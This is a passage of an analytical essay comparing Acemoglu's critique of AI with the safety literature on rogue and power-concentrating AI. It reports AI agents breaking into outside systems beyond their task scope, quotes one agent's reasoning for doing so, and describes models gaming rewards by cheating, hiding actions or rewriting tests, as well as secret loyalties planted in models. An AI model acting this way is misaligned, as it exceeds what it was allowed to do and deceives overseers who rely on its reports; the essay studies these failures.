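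He also doubts that AGI would put everyone out of work, because many problems are political. If an AGI gave him a better plan for organizing MIT, he said, MIT would not reorganize itself the next day. Acemoglu replied that it would if the people with the AGI also had dictatorial powers, which brought the conversation back to Corporation X.

Johnson describes the danger in terms of ownership and jobs. In *Simon Johnson*, a September 2025 interview, he told Becker that relatively few people control the direction of AI. He feared that they would become extremely rich while others got "crappy jobs" and democracy became more polarized. After the British government named him chair of its new AI Economics Institute in June 2026, he told Wong (2026), in *Nobel laureate Simon Johnson on the AI race and China's 'over-automation' risks*, that AI would by default replace many people in routine jobs,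 but that nobody knows for sure yet. Neither interview shows that he shares Acemoglu's views on superintelligence.

### Whether the talk distracts people

Acemoglu was not alone in calling superintelligence a distraction. In a 2023 editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, the editors of Nature told people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the British House of Lords has also warned against letting exaggerated fears for human existence distract policymakers. But the near-term dangers the Lords listed were cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. So even if lawmakers stopped thinking about superintelligence, they might not turn to wages or workplace surveillance.

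Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, tested the claim on the public in three online experiments in 2024. The experiments involved 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ only in what they read about. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

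The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. The last column gives the probability that chance alone would produce an effect at least this large, adjusted for the number of hypotheses the researchers tested.

| Rating | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
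| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harm is likely | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

People who read about extinction became more worried about it, but generally no less worried about immediate harms. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

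The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in May, which is what the distraction claim predicts but narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. The drop did not recur in June. The June figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a drop as large as May's. Hoes and Gilardi call the evidence on immediate harms mixed and conclude that there is no consistent sign of distraction.

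This is good evidence that frightening headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. However, participants could rate every danger highly, while a parliament with limited time or a research agency with a fixed budget has to choose among them. Reading five headlines once is also very different from following years of news coverage, and few participants can have been officials who decide what to fund or regulate.

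*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. The experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but they do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The paper also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

To test that, researchers would need to track grants, hearings and regulators' staffing before and after a surge of concern, such as the one in May 2023, when leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction. They would also need to know where the money would otherwise have gone. A donor who funds research on rogue AI might otherwise have funded pandemic prevention, in which case the donation took no money away from helping warehouse workers.

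### Distorted intelligence

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside computer systems while pursuing assigned tasks. Acemoglu wrote that safety researchers at both companies then either resigned or admitted that the race to build more advanced AI was irresponsible.

He agreed that the models were acting against human objectives, but asked "*Which* humans? *Whose* objectives?" He pointed out that the leaders of AI companies have very different interests from American workers or people in developing countries. He therefore separated the alignment of AI with society from "the more urgent challenge of preventing superintelligent rogue AI." He wrote that both matter and call for different responses, though five years earlier he had told people to stop worrying about rogue superintelligence.

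He still doesn't think the models are too advanced, and he sees no compelling evidence that they will escape human control "if they are better trained and monitored." His conclusion depends heavily on that condition, and many safety researchers worry that nobody knows how to train and monitor much more capable models well enough.

Acemoglu blames the way companies train their models, which he thinks may produce distorted intelligence. His explanation has five steps.

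1. A company starts with a large general model and improves it at particular tasks, such as coding, legal work or advanced mathematics. It does this through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many things and training strengthens whatever scores well.

2. The scores are imperfect. They measure things like users' approval, the time users spend, the share of simple tasks the model completes, or its results on standard tests.

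3. Training pushes the model toward a high score whether or not it does what people wanted. It may learn to cheat, hide what it did, give wrong answers confidently or flatter the user.

4. The company adjusts the weights of the entire model, meaning the numbers that determine its behavior, instead of building a separate model for each task. What the model learned from one flawed score may therefore distort its performance elsewhere.

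5. Each round adds abilities but also makes the whole less reliable. Acemoglu compares the result to a "brittle house of cards."

A small example shows how a score can reward cheating. Suppose a finished task earns 10 points, an unfinished one earns nothing, and cheating costs 10 points if the company catches it. The company catches one cheat in five, and every other cheat passes as a finished task. Cheating then earns on average

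0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points,

while honest work earns 10 points times its chance of success. Training will favor cheating on any task where honest work succeeds less than 60 percent of the time, and most of all on impossible tasks. In the OpenAI incident, one agent noted in its written reasoning that the break-in was outside the intended scope, but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it." Anthropic attributed its own incidents partly to a willingness to do harm "in the narrow pursuit of a task."

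The first three steps are well established. Acemoglu calls the rest a suspicion and says the models are too complex for anyone to be sure. Some evidence supports the fourth step. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure computer code and not tell the user. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions that had nothing to do with code.

### Simpler measures and narrower models

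Acemoglu proposes using simpler measures that are harder to game and confining models to clearly defined domains such as legal work. In the Norwegian version of his article, Agenda Magasin's *Vi har bygget en motor uten å sørge for at bilen kan* (2026), he says the AI in the OpenAI incident may be like a car with a good engine whose steering and brakes don't work. If so, he argues, we shouldn't drive it until it is roadworthy. He says most people instead imagine a supercar that has developed a will of its own and wants to take the wheel from an inferior driver.

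A simple measure can still be easy to game. "All tests passed" is a very simple measure, but a coding agent can satisfy it by rewriting the tests. For a legal tool, a company can check whether a cited case exists and contains the quoted words more easily than it can check whether the advice was good. In the example above, the company could also solve the problem by catching at least half of the cheats, because cheating would then earn nothing on average, but that might require more elaborate checks.

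The company can confine a model to one domain in two ways. It can train a separate model for legal work, which might stop bad habits from spreading between tasks. It can also limit what the model can access, so that a legal tool can't reach other organizations' computers. The second measure would have done more to prevent the break-ins, because a specialized coding model could still learn to cheat at coding.

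Acemoglu had recommended specialized models before he used them to explain the break-ins. In July 2026 he told Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that they would make AI less centralized and use high-quality data better, and that China was doing more of this than the United States. He objected to pursuing AGI through large language models because it was "sucking all of our energy and all of our resources." Since he already favored specialized models for other reasons, the case for them as a safety measure needs its own evidence. They may still be the right remedy, and a policy that serves both purposes is attractive.

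### Gans's reply

Acemoglu asked on Twitter whether the problem is superintelligence or distorted intelligence. He added that people were confusing intelligence with goal-driven, autonomous behavior, which even plants and insects show. In his view, real intelligence is general, holistic and usually well adapted to its environment.

Gans agreed with part of this. In films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the dangerous computer has a mind of its own. In machine learning, by contrast, a person always chooses the objective, and the people who rate a model's answers during training impose their judgment on the model. Whose objectives an AI follows is therefore a good question, and Gans thought science fiction had missed it.

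But he rejected the choice between the two kinds of intelligence, because AI can be "super AND distorted." He cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which destroys everything people value to make more. The machine pursues a badly chosen goal extremely well. Gans called this the traditional concern of the AI safety literature.

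Such a machine is dangerous because it can get what it was built to pursue. Acemoglu could reply that it isn't truly intelligent, since it is so badly adapted to the world around it, but calling it something else wouldn't make it less dangerous.

Gans also disliked the remedy, which he described as "walls on use", as if AI were a dangerous pathogen. He thought such walls would discourage experiments and leave discovery to a few people. If companies and governments had taken this approach from the start, he wrote, most people would never have used AI, and start-ups would have had no chance. He admitted he was biased, because very cautious rules would probably forbid his own start-up. He would rather deal with problems as they appear, as we do with people, who have distortions too.

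Acemoglu should worry about leaving AI to a few people, since that is his main complaint about the industry. Whether restrictions on AI would concentrate power depends largely on who designs them. Many small companies could make specialized tools, but a licensing system for general models might allow only the largest companies to experiment.

The comparison with people is less convincing. A dishonest employee works at human speed, in one place, and can go to prison. A company can run thousands of copies of a flawed model at once, and all of them may make the same mistake. Learning from mistakes is a good policy for errors like a bad menu translation, but much less so for an attack on a hospital's computers. Acemoglu and Lensman drew this distinction when they argued for slower adoption where harm is irreversible.

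### How far this differs from specification gaming

Safety researchers use the term specification gaming for behavior that satisfies the literal goal but not its purpose. In a 2016 report, OpenAI described an agent it had trained to play a boat-racing game for points. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting the same targets as they reappeared. It scored about 20 percent higher than human players without finishing the race. Amodei co-wrote the report, and Acemoglu now criticizes Amodei's company for the same kind of failure.

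The first three steps of Acemoglu's explanation describe specification gaming, though he doesn't call it that. Economists also know the problem from their own field, since employees who earn a bonus for one measurable result tend to neglect the rest of their work.

His fourth step is a claim about how the damage spreads, but the experiment with insecure code shows that safety researchers were already studying that too. He mostly adds an emphasis on choice. He treats the problem, much like automation, as a consequence of how companies decided to build AI, and he compares it to social media companies' pursuit of growth and a few narrow metrics.

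Acemoglu and many safety researchers disagree mainly about what happens as models improve. Acemoglu expects a distorted model to malfunction and collapse more often as people demand more from it. The safety researchers expect a more capable model to find more ways of gaming its goal and to hide them better. The break-ins fit the safety researchers' view somewhat better, because getting into another organization's computers takes skill and persistence. Flattery and confident wrong answers fit Acemoglu's view, since they make a model less useful.

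Acemoglu is also less certain than his house-of-cards comparison suggests. He told Stewart that he couldn't rule out AI transforming work within five years, and that "uncertainty is a very bad reason to be complacent." He was talking about jobs, but the same reasoning applies to losing control of AI.

Researchers could test part of the disagreement. If Acemoglu is right, specialized models trained on measures that are hard to game should cheat less than general models with the same skill at the task. If specialized models cheat just as much, and more cleverly as they improve, narrowing their training won't be enough, and people will have to limit what the models can access.

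## Where safety advocates share the worry about concentrated power

Limits on what a model can access protect people from a rogue model but not from its owners. Many AI safety researchers worry about those owners too. Like Acemoglu with his Corporation X, they suppose that AI does what it is told and ask who would control it. Their accounts differ mainly in how fast most people would lose power and who would end up with it.

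### Coups without accomplices

Anyone who wants to seize a country by force needs help from many people. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, some of the troops he sent to the National Assembly held back, and lawmakers voted against the decree within hours. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could make such help unnecessary, and they describe three ways this could happen.

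- A head of government replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him or her personally.
- Somebody at an AI company, or a foreign spy, builds a secret loyalty into a model that the army later installs.
- A small group has sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning.

Political scientists often treat a coup as a coordination problem, because an officer will usually join only if he expects others to. A leader with obedient machines doesn't have that problem. Acemoglu worries more about persuasion than force, but executives could persuade a government to automate its army, which someone could then use for a coup.

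Davidson has pointed out that this closely resembles the fear of rogue AI, except that the superhuman AI seizes power for the few people who control it rather than for itself. An auditor who can find a hidden goal in a model can probably also find a hidden loyalty. Someone plotting to seize power might also make an AI takeover more likely, since they would have to trust AI systems with weapons and would have few people left to restrain them.

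Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, outside auditors to check it for secret loyalties, and several parties to have access to the most capable systems. These measures are concrete, but the company leaders and heads of government who would have to adopt them are the people they are meant to restrain. These leaders are much more likely to agree while none of them has a clear lead.

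### Institutions that stop depending on people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose influence without anyone plotting to take it. They think people influence the economy and the state both through deliberate acts, such as voting or boycotting a company, and because institutions can't function without their work. They consider the second source of influence more important, though easy to overlook because institutions have always needed human work.

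They give the example of coffee shops, which sell people coffee because people have money, and most people have money because they can do useful work. Governments similarly need citizens to pay taxes and to staff the army, the police and the courts. An official or soldier can refuse an order, and a government that treats people badly enough risks a revolt.

Competition could remove this dependence on people one decision at a time. A company that has people review each purchase may lose business to one that lets AI decide, and an army that waits for human approval may lose to a faster one. This could happen even if each AI system did exactly what its user asked, so aligning individual systems wouldn't solve the problem.

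Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose people receive 80 percent of an economy's income. If the economy grows twentyfold while their income doubles, their share drops to 8 percent. They live better than before but have little say in what the economy produces, which is relative disempowerment. The disempowerment becomes absolute if AI-run businesses then bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford food or heating.

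The usual answer is that one institution can correct another, as when the state taxes AI to pay everyone an income after wages collapse. Kulveit and colleagues say this shifts the burden from the economy to the state, which is itself losing its reasons to serve people. A government that relies on taxes from its citizens needs them to be productive, but it would have economic leverage over them if it paid them an income instead.

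The safety researchers also write that labor's share of American GDP has stayed near 60 percent for over a century, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues report a drop after 1981. The two groups use different measures, but if the economists are right, workers began gradually losing leverage well before modern AI, and earlier than the safety researchers suggest.

The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that such scenarios assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. That assumption needs defending, because a slow decline gives voters years to object. Kulveit and colleagues reply that fast growth may hide the loss and that companies will use their new wealth to influence politics and culture. This could happen, but voters in American towns that lost jobs to Chinese imports noticed the losses and changed how they voted. The scenario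 is most convincing if most people are getting richer as they lose influence.

### States that no longer profit from their citizens

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect the powerful to lose interest in everyone else once AGI does the work. Suppose a government spends $10 billion on schools, the schooling later raises output by $40 billion, and the government collects 30 percent of that in tax. It gets back $12 billion, so even a ruler who cares nothing for children has a reason to fund them. If AI does most of the work and the same schools raise output by only $8 billion, the government gets back $2.4 billion.

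*The Intelligence Curse* takes its name from the "resource curse", in which states neglect their citizens because their wealth comes from natural resources. Companies would also change, through what Drago and Laine call "pyramid replacement". They would stop hiring beginners, then lay people off from the bottom upward.

Norway is a counterexample, with a great deal of oil and excellent public services, but it was already a stable democracy when companies found the oil in 1969. Researchers also disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that it did, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over a much longer period, found in 2011 that it generally didn't. The analogy is therefore a better argument for strengthening institutions before the money arrives than for a forecast of what AGI will do to a well-run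 democracy.

There may be little time for that. Drago thinks the outcome will be settled within one to five years after AI becomes better, cheaper and more reliable than people at most economic activity.

Drago and Laine want developers to build technology that keeps people economically relevant, and they want stronger democratic institutions. This is very close to what Acemoglu means by redirecting AI, though they reached it by thinking about AGI, which Acemoglu expects much later than they do. Drago also co-founded Workshop Labs, which works on privacy-preserving AI. He discussed the privacy risks of AI training in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025). Acemoglu and colleagues have a similar concern when they object to companies training AI on their employees' know-how.

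### Economists who consider the extreme case

Some economists study catastrophic outcomes that the MIT group mostly leaves aside. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) praises *Power and Progress* but calls it "regular" political economy, because it covers likely outcomes that are bad but not catastrophic. Acemoglu and Johnson were reassured that AI wasn't advancing fast enough to cause mass joblessness. Carvalho examines a less likely case in which AGI arrives and most people become very poor or even die.

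He describes three processes that could make the damage worse. The first is economic concentration. Governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals give AI companies special legal treatment, and the companies use their advantage to buy up much of the rest of the economy, including energy and logistics. Because AI matters so much to national security, the companies then become part of the security state. They could punish a country by cutting off its AI, much as a general strike cuts off its labor.

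In the second process, elites stop depending on other people's work, so they have no reason to keep paying for public education or to support a universal basic income. Carvalho compares ordinary workers to Japan's samurai, whose skill with a sword was useless against peasant conscripts with modern rifles.

The third is a collapse of human productivity. People who expect to compete with AI put less effort into learning, and the next generation has fewer skilled people to learn from. AI would then overtake people sooner, partly because people were becoming less skilled. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar process in which companies and workers stop investing in a skill before any machine can replace it.

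According to Carvalho, only economic concentration depends on how well the leading companies are protected from competitors, so cheap open-source models would not prevent the other two kinds of concentration.

In the most pessimistic passages, Carvalho also treats the elite as one group with one interest. But rich people compete with each other, care about relatives and employees, and often sell to the mass market. Some would probably side with the majority, as factory owners and aristocrats did in some nineteenth-century fights over labor laws.

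Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig describe a less dramatic way AI could concentrate power in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025). They start from Hayek's observation that much useful knowledge is local. A shop manager knows things about the customers that headquarters doesn't, which is a good reason to let the manager decide. If AI can record that knowledge and process it centrally, headquarters can decide instead, and central ownership becomes more efficient. AEI used Hayek's argument to object to officials steering technology. Better AI would weaken that objection, but it would also remove a practical limit on how much a single company or government can control.

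### The premise that both camps share

All these writers think ordinary people have power partly because others need them. Restrepo reached the same conclusion from his model of AGI.

The premise also agrees with Acemoglu's older work. He and Robinson argued that European elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century largely because they feared revolution. A promise to spend more on the poor wasn't credible, since the elite could break it once the unrest ended, but the vote gave people lasting influence. If AI surveillance and automated police made revolution hopeless, an elite would not need to make such a concession. The study of Chinese facial recognition suggests that AI can already help a government reduce unrest. Acemoglu's theory of democracy therefore has more in common with the safety literature than most of what he has written about superintelligence.

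Retired people are a problem for the premise because they show that political rights can protect people whose labor nobody needs. They do little paid work and hardly any of them could fight in a revolution, yet they are among the most influential voters in rich democracies. But pensioners are a minority in countries that still depend on workers, and workers have reason to protect them, since most have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Nobody knows whether the same rights would survive if almost nobody's labor were needed.

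The table compares the MIT economists with the three safety accounts.

| | MIT economists | AI-enabled coups | Gradual disempowerment | Intelligence curse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time scale | Under way for decades | Sudden, once AI is capable enough | Gradual, with no sudden jump | A few years after AGI |
| AI it requires | Today's is enough | Better than experts at hacking, weapons or strategy | Competitive with people in almost every role | Better and cheaper than people at most work |
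| Who holds power | Technology companies and governments | A leader or a small group | Institutions run largely by AI, perhaps no person at all | States and companies that own AI |
| What counts as catastrophe | Lost prosperity and the end of liberal democracy | An illegitimate seizure of power | Permanent loss of human influence, possibly extinction | People without leverage in a rich economy |
| Preferred remedy | Pro-worker AI, countervailing power | Audits, limits on use, shared access | Measuring and protecting human influence | Tools that keep people relevant, stronger democracy |

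The camps differ most over what counts as a catastrophe. Acemoglu thinks a rich country has already failed if a few companies dominate its politics. Many safety researchers would call that terrible but think people might recover from it, and they would accept some risk of it to avoid extinction.

### Containing AI or dispersing it

Licensing and secrecy reduce the number of people who can make a fatal mistake with AI, but also the number who could resist those who have it. Suppose *N* developers each have a 1 percent chance of losing control of a very powerful model. The chance that at least one of them does is

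1 − 0.99^*N*.

Suppose also that with only one developer, there is a 20 percent chance that somebody uses the model to seize power, and that with *N* developers, rivals who can fight back lower this to 20/*N* percent. The last column repeats the calculation with a chance of 0.1 percent for each developer.

| Developers | Loss of control | Seizure of power | Sum of the two | Sum with safer models |
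|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 20.0% | 21.0% | 20.1% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 6.7% | 9.6% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 2.0% | 11.6% | 3.0% |
| 30 | 26.0% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 3.6% |

The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why people who agree about both dangers can disagree about policy. Someone who thinks models are hard to control will want very few developers, while someone who worries more about dictators will want many. The last column also suggests that the two camps can help each other, because when models are safer, more people can have them without much extra danger. The calculation leaves out the possibility that rivals may race each other and take more risks, or that they may join forces.

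A single state project is the extreme form of containment. It could end the race between companies and make models harder to steal, but it would also give the government, which already controls the army and the police, sole control of the best AI. Carvalho's account of economic concentration leads to a very similar outcome. In a 2024 essay, Hadshar and Davidson tentatively opposed merging Western AGI work into one project, partly because it would concentrate power. So safety advocates do not all support centralization.

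Wide access has the opposite problem, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and users can train away the safeguards. Wide access may also disperse power less than it seems to, since running AI on a large scale still requires chips and data centers that a few companies control. But it is useful to citizens. The economist Lionel Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that people could use AI agents to compare politicians' statements with the evidence and with their earlier statements. In his bad scenario, which resembles Orwell's *1984*, the state uses AI to watch everyone.

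Separating who holds a powerful model from who decides how to use it removes part of the conflict. A government could keep the model in a few guarded data centers and still require several independent bodies to approve any dangerous use. For example, a president who wanted to turn automated police against a peaceful protest would also need a judge's consent. Developers could train the model to refuse illegal orders from its operator, and outside auditors could check that nobody has changed it.

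This is the most promising compromise, but a determined ruler can replace judges and auditors, as rulers have often done. It also does little to meet Gans's objection to restrictions, because a start-up that wants to try a new use of AI gains nothing from a rule requiring three public bodies to approve it. Such rules make sense for military and police systems, and perhaps for models that can break into other computers, but not for every chatbot.

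### Democratic voice and rule by experts

If only a few institutions may control the most powerful AI, somebody has to decide what they do with it. Acemoglu took up this question on Twitter in October 2026. He found it hard to reconcile the common claims that AI will change every part of life and that a democracy should leave it to experts. If AI is even half as important as its makers say, he wrote, "involving democratic voice is essential."

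Kasy (2022) had made a similar argument while discussing Acemoglu's work in *Democratic control of the means of prediction*. An AI system maximizes some reward using data, so Kasy asks who defines the reward, who owns the data and who does the optimizing. He wants democratic control of all three. This is more specific than "voice", because the public could control one without the others. A parliament might ban an objective but leave the data with the company.

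Acemoglu listed four arguments for relying on experts: politics is too polarized, AI is too complicated for most citizens, competition already disciplines the companies, and the companies' leaders are enlightened enough. He replied that people can overcome polarization, and that big decisions sometimes bring a society together. That seems optimistic about the United States, where big decisions have often divided people further.

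Safety researchers support him better on competition and on the character of AI leaders. Kulveit and colleagues think competition pushes companies and states to hand decisions to machines. The point of *AI-Enabled Coups* is that nobody should have to rely on a leader's good intentions.

AI's complexity is a more serious objection. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly decide how fast the most advanced AI should develop. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Members of such assemblies usually hear from experts before they decide, so they needn't know much about AI at the start. But a global assembly would have no army or courts, so governments would have to carry out its decision.

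Kulveit and colleagues favor faster and more representative democracy but doubt it would be enough. They warn that giving voters more direct power makes the state more vulnerable to whatever influences voters. If people learn about politics mainly from AI systems, the owners of those systems, or the systems themselves, might have more say than the voters. Acemoglu should find this persuasive, since he has warned that AI changes who controls information.

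Gans shares Acemoglu's concern about whose choices AI models reflect, and adds that users may not notice the resulting biases. He cites the historian Jill Lepore's complaint that Anthropic wrote a "constitution" for its AI without a public convention. But he finds Acemoglu inconsistent on safety. Gans thinks confining AI to approved domains is the kind of top-down engineering that Acemoglu criticizes in his book when experts apply it to people.

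The criticism is partly fair, because somebody would have to define the domains and check that companies stay within them. A legislature could choose the limits and leave the checking to experts, as it does with medicines and aircraft. Acemoglu's position is consistent if he means that experts shouldn't choose the goals, but he would still need a way to stop them from doing so.

The heads of AI companies also say they want public control. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called for government and industry to regulate AI in partnership, with a board that includes technical experts. In November 2026 Axios reported that some people inside Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Amodei replied that he did not believe this and had always wanted "legitimate democratic processes" to govern AI. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*,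 the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) answered that nobody voted for building machines to replace people, so building them is incompatible with a truly democratic approach.

Lovely's argument is a little too broad, because it would also apply to the smartphone, which nobody voted for. It is stronger if Amodei is right about how much AI will change. A company that expects to transform everyone's life has a weaker claim to decide alone than one that sells a better phone, and rules made after the transformation can't give the public a choice about whether it should happen.

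The political theorist Danielle Allen criticizes effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety research, on similar grounds. According to Harvard's Ash Center, she calls it "synthetic technocracy" and thinks it favors letting the tech elite accumulate wealth while protecting the losers with policies such as a universal basic income. The safety researchers who write about concentrated power don't fit this description. Kulveit and colleagues worry that dependence on state payments would weaken democracy, and Carvalho doubts that elites would agree to pay.

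How democratically AI can be regulated depends partly on how fast it advances. Acemoglu told an audience in Toronto in April 2026 that widespread automation wouldn't come within the next few years, which he called "good news if you want to actually do regulation" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects*). Safety advocates who expect AGI much sooner may accept rules written hastily by experts because they see no time for anything else. But emergency powers tend to outlast emergencies, so even these advocates have a reason to insist that such rules expire unless a legislature renews them.

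### What members of both camps have signed and could support

Acemoglu signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, published the statement in October 2025. The other signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Acemoglu's signature doesn't mean he thinks superintelligence is near, but the condition about public support fits his argument for democratic voice well.

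A month earlier, Hinton and Bengio had joined another appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for. The organizers' examples included mass surveillance and AI that copies itself without permission.

The two camps could probably agree most easily on limits to surveillance. Acemoglu and Johnson want such limits to protect workers and citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues fear a state that can stop every protest before it begins. Both camps also want to change taxes. Kulveit and colleagues suggest progressive taxes on AI revenue, partly to subsidize human work in important sectors, while Acemoglu and his co-authors would tax capital more and labor less.

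Rules that require a person to make certain decisions would also serve the aims of both the economists and the safety advocates. California's vetoed bill on dismissals by software included such a rule, and safety researchers want others for courts and armies. Kulveit and colleagues call these limits stopgaps, because the more a rule holds companies and countries back, the harder they will try to get around it. They think the limits will work only if many countries adopt them.

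Competition policy is harder to agree on. Carvalho considers it a critical tool, and Acemoglu and colleagues want stricter merger review. Safety advocates who fear a race may want the leading companies to agree to slow down together, but antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back a product. A government could allow agreements on safety tests and pauses while still forbidding the companies to fix prices or buy their rivals.
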